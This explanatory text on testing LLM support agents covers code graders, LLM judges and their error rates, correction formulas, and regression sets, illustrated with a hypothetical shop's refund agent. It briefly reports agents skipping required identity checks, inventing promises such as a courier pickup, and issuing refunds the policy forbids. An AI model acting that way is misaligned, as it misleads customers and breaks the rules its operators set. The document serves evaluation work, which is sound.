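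Repeatable replies help with debugging because an engineer can reproduce a failure exactly. But exact matching still isn't a good test, because a harmless edit to the prompt can change the wording of every reply.

A better test extracts the fact that matters, such as the refund amount, and compares only that, with some tolerance. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Anthropic found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

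### Checking the outcome

Outcome checks, such as the one for the kettle refund, can also be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 agent runs from four benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that grade mainly by code, the experts disagreed with 51 of 312 verdicts. In one run, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Graders also wrongly passed some runs, including one in which the agent had left the database untouched.

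Many of the wrong failures came from comparing the whole final state with a reference copy, so a difference in punctuation or an irrelevant field was enough to fail a run. Vaghasiya and colleagues instead check a list of specific facts, and use an LLM judge only for what code can't check. Their verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs, and the other 19 were all too strict. They used different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that their method is better.

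The list should include forbidden outcomes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accepts any route to the right final state but rejects runs that also create a duplicate support ticket or issue an ineligible refund.

The test code should also save a copy of the database before grading. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader resets the database to replay the reference solution and never restores it. The researchers' own harness read the database after grading, so it did not read the state the agent had left.

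### Path or outcome

An outcome check doesn't detect when an agent skips an identity check, because the database ends up the same. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the task area. An LLM judge found the violations, and the researchers confirmed about 94% of the 131 they checked by hand. They also counted misstating the policy and leaving a question unanswered as violations, so the share of runs with a skipped or forbidden action is smaller.

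A path check examines the tool calls in the transcript. The strictest kind requires a fixed sequence of calls. Anthropic advises against this, and Mohammadi's results support that advice. A rule that required the exact order of the scripted solution caught all 50 runs in which the agent called the wrong tool, and raised no false alarms on correct scripted runs. But when a real model ran the refund desk, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. Most of the 27 had handed the case to a person more than once. Seventeen had done so without checking eligibility, which the desk's written procedure explicitly requires only before money moves.

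Path checks can also be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. The paper's tool, which derives rules from the agent's instructions, penalised the agent for sending text and a tool call in the same message and for remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense". It also penalised the agent for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a step that came from the tool's own predicted plan.

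*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) lists the effects a run must achieve, the tools that can achieve each one, the actions the agent must avoid, and only the ordering requirements that matter. About 15% of the required effects have at least two acceptable tools.

A path check is right when the policy itself prescribes a step, because the shop would object to a run without that step even if the result were correct. Otherwise the outcome is the better thing to check. Only one of the shop's four rules needs a path check:

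| Rule | Code check | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before discussing an order | A successful identity check comes before the first order lookup; other calls may come in between | Path |
| Refund up to $100 without asking anyone | An eligible request leaves exactly one refund of the right amount | Outcome |
| Pass any larger refund to a person | The database shows a handover and no refund by the agent | Outcome |
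| No refund more than 30 days after delivery | No refund has a date more than 30 days after delivery | Outcome |

The shop can go further and build the identity rule into its tools. If the order lookup runs only after the customer has passed the identity check, the agent has no order details to reveal before then. One component test of the lookup tool then covers every conversation, including those the team didn't think to simulate.

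### What code cannot see

Scripted replies test only the mistakes that the test's author thought of, and they don't measure how often the real model makes them. A context assertion shows that a rule was in the request, but the model may still ignore it. *Governance Decay* (2026), which studies rules that compaction deletes, cites separate work by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew. Gamage attributes this to diluted attention in a long context.

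Code also can't reliably judge meaning. It can check that the customer sent a message between the agent's proposal and the refund, but not whether "I suppose so, if that's the only option" counts as a yes. It can also miss false promises. In 50 otherwise correct runs, Mohammadi added an invented sentence to the final reply, such as a promise that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The refund desk's eight rules caught none of these additions because none of the rules checks the reply.

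## Grading by language models and by people

An LLM judge reads the agent's reply, so it can catch a promise the agent invented, such as the courier in Mohammadi's tests. The judge also makes mistakes, and a team that doesn't know how often can't tell whether a lower score means the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

### Writing the rubric

A judge consists of a model, a prompt and a short list of permitted answers. The prompt contains the transcript and a rubric. One of the shop's rubrics might read:

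```
Criterion: the agent promises only what the policy or a tool result supports.

A transcript is graded FAIL if the agent makes a promise without the required support. It is graded PASS if every promise has that support or the agent makes no promises, and UNKNOWN if the transcript ends early or a tool result is missing.

Example of FAIL: "A courier will collect the coat tomorrow." No tool booked one.
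Example of FAIL: "Finance has your request." The log shows no handover.
Example of PASS: "I've refunded $60." The refund tool reported success for $60.
```

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality. It also recommends allowing "Unknown" as an answer, so that the judge doesn't have to make up a verdict when it lacks evidence. The shop should count the unknowns, because a jump after a change is worth investigating.

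Grading one criterion per call costs more, and whether it's worth it depends on the transcript's length. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested six models with several criteria in each call. Accuracy changed little on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. On coding transcripts averaging 49,400 tokens, every model's accuracy fell once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used essays, chat replies and other shorter texts, and reached the same conclusions whether their judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

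The rubrics also have to cover the failures that matter. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's food-ordering agent whose judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as wrong cart contents and mishandled order confirmations, fitted none of those categories. The judge's written notes still described a cart or confirmation fault in 114 of 220 test conversations, and in 113 of those it marked the agent down for brand voice. These marks did not stop a release because the release check did not use the judge's scores. On one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

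### Checking the judge against people

People have to grade some transcripts before they can write a good rubric. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but discovered their criteria by grading. They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to produce. The paper calls this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that experts did the same, and raises the question of how much of the drift is a better standard and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw.

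So the shop's staff should label two batches. They grade the first and revise the rubric until it fits their verdicts. Then they freeze the rubric, grade the second batch without seeing the judge's answers, and compare their verdicts with the judge's. A rubric that merely fits the quirks of the first batch will do worse on the second. Any label from before the last revision should be rechecked, since the person who gave it may have had a different standard in mind.

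A model can't revise grading rubrics well on its own. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the wording of three rubrics without seeing any human labels. The five model judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not improve.

Comparing a judge's grades with human labels gives its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, the share of good trials that it passes. A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate if 10% of trials fail. Only human labels can supply the two rates. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, agreement between repeated runs of a judge measures only the randomness of its output.

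### How accurate judges are

The best judges do about as well as trained people on clear criteria. Peng and colleagues had people label 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, then tested 18 models from early 2026 or before. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding transcripts (89.4%). The human annotators, measured against the final labels, scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the transcripts.

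Two judges with similar accuracy can give different pass rates. On the coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

Breaches of a written policy seem to be harder to judge. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 support conversations of about 17 turns each and planted breaches by secretly altering the agent's instructions. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the turns with a breach, depending on the industry, but it got every turn right, including which rule applied, in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The researchers chose breaches that another LLM judge had missed, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so a current judge should do better on ordinary breaches.

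An LLM judge can also flag far too many cases. For *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 207 cases under four policies and found violations in 20% of them. Their LLM judge flagged 77%. It missed only 4 of the 42 real violations, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases without violations. Its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 27%.

A quick way to check a model grader is to reverse the criterion and see whether its verdict also reverses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict changed for only 17% of the replies written by Gemma and 32% of those written by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of the unchanged verdicts. A team can write its own reversed criteria by hand in a few minutes.

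Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it seems because judges tend to make the same errors, so adding a second judge helps less than one might hope. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Peng and colleagues found much less overlap among three leading models, between 16% and 21% of their errors, but this is still more than independent errors would produce.

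### Repeating the judge

Judge models also give different verdicts when they grade the same replies more than once. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models choose the better of two replies, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task differed from the majority verdict. The replies were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test. One of the models also favoured whichever reply came first, so a team that compares replies in pairs should run each comparison in both orders. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

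Yes-or-no criteria appear to give steadier results. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model marked 435 geometry exams four times against 28 such criteria, and 94.7% of students got the same pass-or-fail result every time. Part of that stability comes from adding up many verdicts, because a few changes rarely move a student across the pass mark.

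A majority vote removes some of the randomness. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes. More votes can't correct an error the judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found scores that were highly repeatable but wrong, with some judges consistently harsh and others consistently lenient.

### How grading errors imitate or hide a regression

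The failure rate a judge reports has two parts, the real failures it flags and the good trials it flags by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10% of the shop's trials really fail, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It marks 13.5% of trials as failures, made up of 9% that really failed and 4.5% that passed. Then the provider updates the judge's model and specificity falls to 92%. The false failures rise to 7.2% and the total to 16.2%, although the product has not changed. That 2.7-point rise is almost as large as the 3-point regression that the shop's 600 paired cases can detect.

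| What changed | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90% | 95% | 13.5% |
| The judge became stricter | 10% | 90% | 92% | 16.2% |
| The product got worse | 13% | 90% | 95% | 16.1% |
| The product got worse and the judge made fewer false alarms | 13% | 90% | 98% | 13.4% |

The second and third rows look the same on a dashboard. In the last row, an improvement in the judge hides a real regression.

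Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the stricter judge, the corrected rate is (0.162 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1), or 10%, which is the true rate. If the team doesn't know about the update and still uses the old specificity of 95%, it gets 13.2%. The apparent regression is then 3.2 points, which is larger than it would be with no correction.

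The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is also the factor by which a judge's errors shrink a real difference. With a *J* of 0.85, a 3-point regression appears as 2.55 points. Detecting it takes about 38% more cases, before counting the extra changes in results that the judge's errors cause. The judge in *PROBE* had a *J* of 0.17, so a 3-point regression would appear as about half a point.

The correction is close to useless for rare failures. Suppose one trial in 1,000 fails, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 trials, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 999 of the 99,900 good trials. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged trials are real failures.

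To correct that count, the team would need to know the specificity to within much less than 0.1 percentage points, since an error of that size is as large as the failure rate itself. Even a margin of 0.1 points takes about 38,000 labelled good trials. Having people read the 1,089 flagged transcripts is much less work and would find the 90 real failures, though not the ten that the judge missed. The team can estimate how many failures the judge misses by planting known failures and counting how many it flags. If a judge flags nothing, as happened with the release check in Zhang and colleagues' study, no formula can recover the true rate.

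Faults in code graders and test instructions distort scores in the same way, sometimes by far more. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic's repairs. The faults included rigid number matching, some ambiguous task descriptions, and some tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The change of harness may account for some of the 53-point gain. Before the repairs, the suite could not have revealed a regression on the tasks it wrongly failed, because they were already failing.

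METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the graders for some of its tasks required a higher score than the one the agent was instructed to reach. As a result, models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than models that ignored it. Anthropic doesn't trust a score until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

### When the judge changes

The shop should hold the judge's model version, rubric and settings constant and record them with every result. Providers eventually retire old model versions, so the shop will have to change the judge at some point and needs to keep its old transcripts for when it does.

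Suppose the shop has saved the 600 transcripts from its last release. It runs the new judge on them and gets a failure rate of about 16.2%, where the old judge gave 13.5%. The transcripts haven't changed, so the whole difference comes from the judge. From then on, the shop uses only the new judge's verdicts to compare the old and new versions of the product. It also runs the new judge on the human-labelled batch to measure its sensitivity and specificity.

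Judging live conversations is harder, because new ones arrive constantly and the product may change in the same week as the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes in a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and has the current judge grade them repeatedly. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most scores by two to seven points out of 100. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five live items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every twenty items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a separate test with a much harsher judge, the smaller set-up wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48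 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

Li's method uses a statistical test that stays valid however often the team checks the results. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new result, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected failure rate:

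[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *f*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *f*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *r* is the reported failure rate on *n* cases, *f* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity measured on *m*₁ labelled failures, and *c* is specificity measured on *m*₀ labelled good trials. (Their full interval adds small adjustments for short samples.)

For the shop's 600 cases, with a reported rate of 13.5% and a corrected rate of 10%, the 95% interval would be ±3.2 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Estimating them from 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled good trials widens it to ±5.6 points. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because good trials are much more common than failures. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about four fifths of them to good trials and narrow the interval to ±4.9 points. The estimates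 of the judge's error rates will be wrong unless the team chooses which trials to label without looking at the judge's verdicts, or adjusts for having looked.

Sometimes it's better to grade by hand than to use a judge. If the true failure rate were 3%, grading 200 random trials by hand would measure it to about ±2.4 points. Using the same 200 labels to correct the judge would give ±3.6 points at best, however many trials the judge graded. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and found that none was accurate enough to beat hand grading with the same number of labels. The judge becomes worthwhile when the team can use one set of labels for many releases.

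That reuse is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every version. If it does, the true difference between two versions is the reported difference divided by *J*, and much of the uncertainty about specificity cancels out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where the judge's errors differed between models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's grades placed Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them (*J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points.

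Two versions of the shop's agent will usually resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do. But an edit that makes replies longer or more apologetic could change how the judge grades them, so the shop should have people label some transcripts from each version. If *J* differs clearly between the versions, the shop should rely on the human labels to compare them.

### When people disagree

All of this assumes that the human label is correct, but people often disagree. In Peng and colleagues' study, two trained groups gave the same label 90.4% of the time, even after the researchers had removed ambiguous criteria. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. In OpenAI's study, clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

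Errors in the labels make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a perfect judge faces labels that are wrong 5% of the time, and 10% of trials really fail. Of every 1,000 trials, people label 140 as failures, of which 95 really failed and 45 did not. The judge flags only the 95 real failures among these, so its measured sensitivity is 68%. Two people should therefore label each trial independently and resolve disagreements by rereading the transcript.

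Some disagreements between graders can't be resolved because the criterion allows more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and factual accuracy. If the shop's staff can't agree whether "I suppose so, if that's the only option" counts as a yes, the policy needs a clearer rule. Until it has one, the case shouldn't count for or against a release. The judge model can't reliably identify these cases by itself. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at most a weak correlation between a judge's uncertainty and disagreement among people.

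People's standards also shift over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with the same control ideas in each. The change in the controls' ratings showed how far the raters' standards had moved, and the researchers subtracted it from the second wave's ratings. The shop can do the same by slipping a few old transcripts into each new round of labelling. If staff now fail transcripts they passed in the spring, some of the rise in the failure rate comes from stricter grading.

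## Regression sets built from past failures

Once a team has graders it trusts, it can check that the failures it has fixed stay fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends building the regression set from the product's core workflows and from failures the team has already seen. Anthropic suggests looking for those failures in the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the ones that hurt users most.

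### From a bug report to a test case

Suppose the shop's finance team notices that the agent refunded the $90 coat 41 days after delivery. An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure. She restores the prompt, harness and model version that were live that day, loads the conversation up to the customer's second request, and runs the agent 20 times. It gives the refund in six runs. If she had run it only once, it would probably have correctly refused, and she might have closed the report.

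Most of the conversation is unrelated to the failure, so she then shortens the case by removing a few messages at a time and measuring the failure rate again. Removing a discussion of shoe sizes makes no difference. When the conversation gets too short for the harness to summarise it, the failures stop, which suggests the summary causes them. She keeps just enough messages to trigger the summary. A case that started from a ready-made bad summary would be shorter, but it would bypass the code that needs fixing.

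Next she writes variants with boots instead of a coat, an angrier customer, and a delivery 31 days ago. These catch a fix that only tells the agent not to refund coats. She also adds the opposite case, in which the coat arrived 12 days ago and the agent should give the refund after an equally long conversation. Without it, an agent that refused every refund late in a conversation would pass. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested web search in Claude, so its tests had to include both questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

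Finally, she tests the case itself. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known good output that passes all the graders, to show that the task is possible. The graders should also fail the transcript of the original incident. The old version should fail the new case about as often as it failed in the reproduction, and the repaired version should pass. If the repair did nothing and the agent still failed 30% of the time, it would pass nine trials in a row only 4% of the time. Confirming a repair takes more trials when the failure is rarer.

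Regression cases can also come from attacks. In the risk-based framework, testers look for prompts that make the product break its rules, then turn some of the successful ones into reproducible tests.

### Moving capability tests into the set

The regression set also grows when the agent masters a new task, such as exchanges. But if the shop promotes every exchange case that passes three trials in a row, about half of the cases with a true pass rate of 80% will get in by luck. They will then fail one run in five, and each failure will look like a regression. The shop can avoid this by running fresh trials after promotion and using only those as the case's baseline.

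Anthropic points out that the same runs provide baselines for response time, token use and cost. A token baseline would have shown the sudden rise in Qwen Code's token use.

### Why the gate can't require every case to pass

In ordinary software, a team can block any release that fails a single regression test. Suppose the shop applies this rule to 200 cases, each of which the agent passes 99% of the time. The chance that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so the rule would block an unchanged product 87% of the time. For an unchanged product to pass 95% of the time, each case would have to fail less than once in about 3,900 trials.

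A common remedy for flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, is to rerun any that fail. With one retry, the gate blocks the unchanged product only 2% of the time. But a case whose pass rate has fallen from 99% to 70% still passes at least one of two runs 91% of the time. Anthropic calls the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. It is a suitable measure for a tool that can make several attempts and keep the best, but not for an agent that handles refunds, because the customer gets the result of the first attempt.

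A better rule uses more trials and compares each case with its own history. For example, the shop could run every case five times, then run 20 fresh trials of any case that failed at least once. It would flag the case if at least three of those 20 trials failed. It would leave the first five out of the count because it chose the case for having failed at least one of them.

| Rule for 200 cases that normally pass 99% of the time | Chance of blocking an unchanged product | Chance of catching one case that has fallen to 70% | Trials |
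|---|---|---|---|
| Every case must pass once | 87% | 30% | 200 |
| Retry each failure once | 2% | 9% | About 202 |
| Five trials, then 20 more for any case with a failure | 1% | 80% | About 1,200 |

The limit of three failures is right only for a case that normally passes 99% of the time. A case that has passed 80% of the time normally fails four runs in 20, so an equally strict limit would be 11 failures. That limit would miss a fall from 80% to 60% nearly nine times in ten. A flaky case therefore gives little protection against regressions, and the shop should find out whether the agent, the grader or the instructions cause the variation.

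Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows a similar rule from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which therapists use to judge whether an individual patient has really improved. Cacioli treats each test item as a patient and repeated generations as repeated measurements. A change counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times its measurement error. That threshold is too loose for a release gate, since a 5% error rate on 200 cases allows about ten false flags.

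The shop should also keep all of each case's results since it entered the set. If the shop compares each release only with the previous one, a case's pass rate can slip from 99% to 97% and then to 95% without either drop looking unusual. Somebody should read the transcript after even one of the worst failures, such as paying a customer twice.

### Cases that break while the average rises

A new version can score higher overall than the old one and still fail cases that the old one passed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls such a change from right to wrong a negative flip.

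Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested ten possible updates among five OpenAI models on classifying online comments as toxic or not. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. When an update raised accuracy, it still made at least one previously correct answer wrong 87.9% of the time. One update raised accuracy by 7.7 points but made 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong.

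Those models are obsolete, but newer ones behave similarly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small open models. Every update raised average accuracy, but each also broke problems the old model had solved. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems the study could use, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found that updates with smaller overall improvements broke more answers that had been correct.

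Rerunning only the cases that were difficult for the old version would mean fewer tests but would miss many regressions. Ma and colleagues ran each model 20 times on the same inputs, and in 63.8% of the regressions the answers did not vary from run to run. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's confidence could predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. They compared random pairs of answers, one that became wrong and one that stayed correct. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about the answer that became wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs for five of the updates. On HumanEval, the range was only 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%. No other signal they tried worked for every task and update.

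Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

### Tracking regressions by slice

Because single answers flip so often, Ma and colleagues proposed testing by slice. A test would fail if a slice's pass rate dropped by more than a set amount.

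In one study, 90% of the regressions on a set of 174 GitHub discussions were in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderation team would want to know that most of an update's new errors are missed abuse. Because the set is small, finer breakdowns, such as toxicity about politics, rest on few examples.

*CASPER* automates the idea for coding agents. It describes each of 500 bug-fixing tasks by how the agent worked on it, for instance how much of the run it spent testing and how many files it edited. A search algorithm then sorts the tasks into slices of between 5 and 19. It favours slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either passed nearly every task or failed nearly every one. The researchers compared the slices before and after four changes:

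| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of text commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes raised the overall score, but with each of them, scores fell on some slices. Some of those slices probably got worse by chance, since one extra failure is enough to count as a regression. The way *CASPER* builds slices makes this more likely. A slice of tasks that all passed on the old version can only stay the same or get worse. If each of six such tasks had a 10% chance of failing on a rerun, the slice would count as regressed 47% of the time even though the agent hadn't changed.

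To save computing, *CASPER* also runs only one to four tasks per slice on the new version, then ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. This ranking did 8% to 49% better than a random order on a measure that rewards finding the regressed slices early. A random order is a weak baseline, but running even one task per slice helped.

The shop can avoid the problem with chance by defining its slices before it sees any results. It can draw some from its policy, such as identity checks, small refunds, large refunds and late refunds. It still has to allow for testing several slices at once. With ten independent slices, each tested at the 5% level, 40% of harmless changes would set off at least one alarm. Using a stricter level for each slice, or rerunning any slice that looks worse, would lower that percentage.

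### Slicing by kind of fault

Results can also be sliced by type of fault. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva et al., 2025) had pairs of models write Python code ten times per task and compared the results for correctness, errors, readability and speed. Moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o reduced incorrect code by about 4 percentage points on an extended version of HumanEval, but increased missing imports or declarations by nearly 11. On a set of more realistic tasks, missing imports or declarations rose by 52 points and incorrect code by 12. A team that had checked only correctness on the extended HumanEval would have expected an improvement.

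Moving from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini improved correctness on both sets, but the new model's code ran significantly slower on 80% of the HumanEval tasks. The slowdown on each task may have been small.

The researchers also tried replacing the unit tests with an LLM judge. On one pair of models, the judge reported a 3-point regression in correctness where the unit tests showed a 2-point improvement. The judge identified only 40% of the incorrect programs.

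*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) attaches a release rule to each slice. A team writes a contract stating what the model must do, groups the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks an update if any group falls below its threshold. In the paper's example, database code must pass more than 95% of the time, all structured output must be in the right format, and no security violations are allowed.

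They tried the approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable between models, but output for tasks that required JSON did not. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data that the receiving program would not expect. An average over all 25 prompts could have hidden these failures.

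Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and say they set the thresholds by intuition. A 100% threshold has the same flaw as a gate that requires every case to pass. A product that gets the format right 99% of the time would miss it in about 40% of 50-trial runs.

### Updates nobody announced

The shop can run its regression set before its own releases, but the provider may change the model at other times. Ma and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice in 2023 without any change visible to developers. In their tests, moving from the March version to the June version cut accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but raised it with a prompt that included examples. A team facing such an update should also retest its older prompts, because one of them may now work better.

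A chance failure can easily look like a silent update. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign that the provider's systems had changed. But a model that made this mistake 20% of the time would pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

The best protection is to request a dated model version, if the provider offers one, and to run the regression set on a schedule even when the shop has changed nothing. Jackson and Khan used nightly runs with automatic pass thresholds for a data-analysis agent they built at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. If the shop's results get worse on a night when its own code and prompts stayed the same, it can look for a change in the provider's model, the judge or the test environment. The nightly runs also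 provide the history needed to apply the rule for flaky cases.

### Keeping the cases useful

A case that has passed every night for a year may show that the agent is reliable, or it may no longer be able to fail. The shop can check by deliberately breaking a test copy of the product. For example, an engineer deletes the 30-day rule from the system prompt and runs the late-refund cases. If they still pass because the refund tool now blocks late refunds, they no longer test the model's judgement. A component test can cover the tool at much lower cost, and the shop can drop most of the late-refund conversations.

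Other cases become wrong when the policy changes. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days, the agent should refund the coat on day 41, but the old case will fail it for doing so. When an agent fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. Even a well-made case can reject a good answer. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's author had planned. Somebody should therefore read the transcript before calling a new failure a regression.

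This upkeep needs an owner. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing infrastructure, while product teams and experts in each field write most of the cases. The company also encourages product managers, salespeople and customer support staff to contribute, because they know best what users need.

### Tuning to the test

Each time the shop changes a prompt to fix a failed case, that case becomes weaker evidence of how well the prompt will work for other customers. Jackson and Khan call this test contamination. They warn against editing a prompt in response to particular test failures or copying failed cases into it as examples. They consider it safer to switch to a stronger model, adjust the temperature or make general changes to the prompt.

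A regression set can't follow that advice completely, since its purpose is to record particular failures that the team then fixes. The shop can instead split the variants of each incident, so that engineers work with one half and the other is held back until release. If the coat and boots cases pass but the held-out case about a lamp fails, the repair was too narrow. Once engineers have read a held-out failure and changed the prompt to fix it, that case belongs in the visible half, and the shop needs a new held-out case.

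Even the safer changes can inflate a score if the team tries enough of them. Suppose the shop tests ten equally good prompts and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above the prompt's true pass rate, even if nobody has looked at the failed cases. Running the winning prompt on held-out cases gives a fairer estimate, as long as the shop chooses the winner before that run.

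### Failures the set has never seen

Held-out variants are still variants of known failures. Jackson and Khan point out that a fixed set of tests can't reveal kinds of failure that didn't exist when the tests were written. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, and the agent refunds them in cash. The agent could still pass all 200 cases on every trial, because none of them involves a gift card. Someone would have to find the failure another way, such as by trying to break the agent, replaying a conversation or reading a customer's complaint, before it could be added to the set.

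## Experiments on how behaviour changes over long conversations

Suppose the shop's agent refuses a late refund on turn 2 of one conversation but gives the same refund on turn 30 of another. A turn is one customer message and the agent's reply. Any of four faults could explain this difference, which people would call drift, and each fault needs a different repair.

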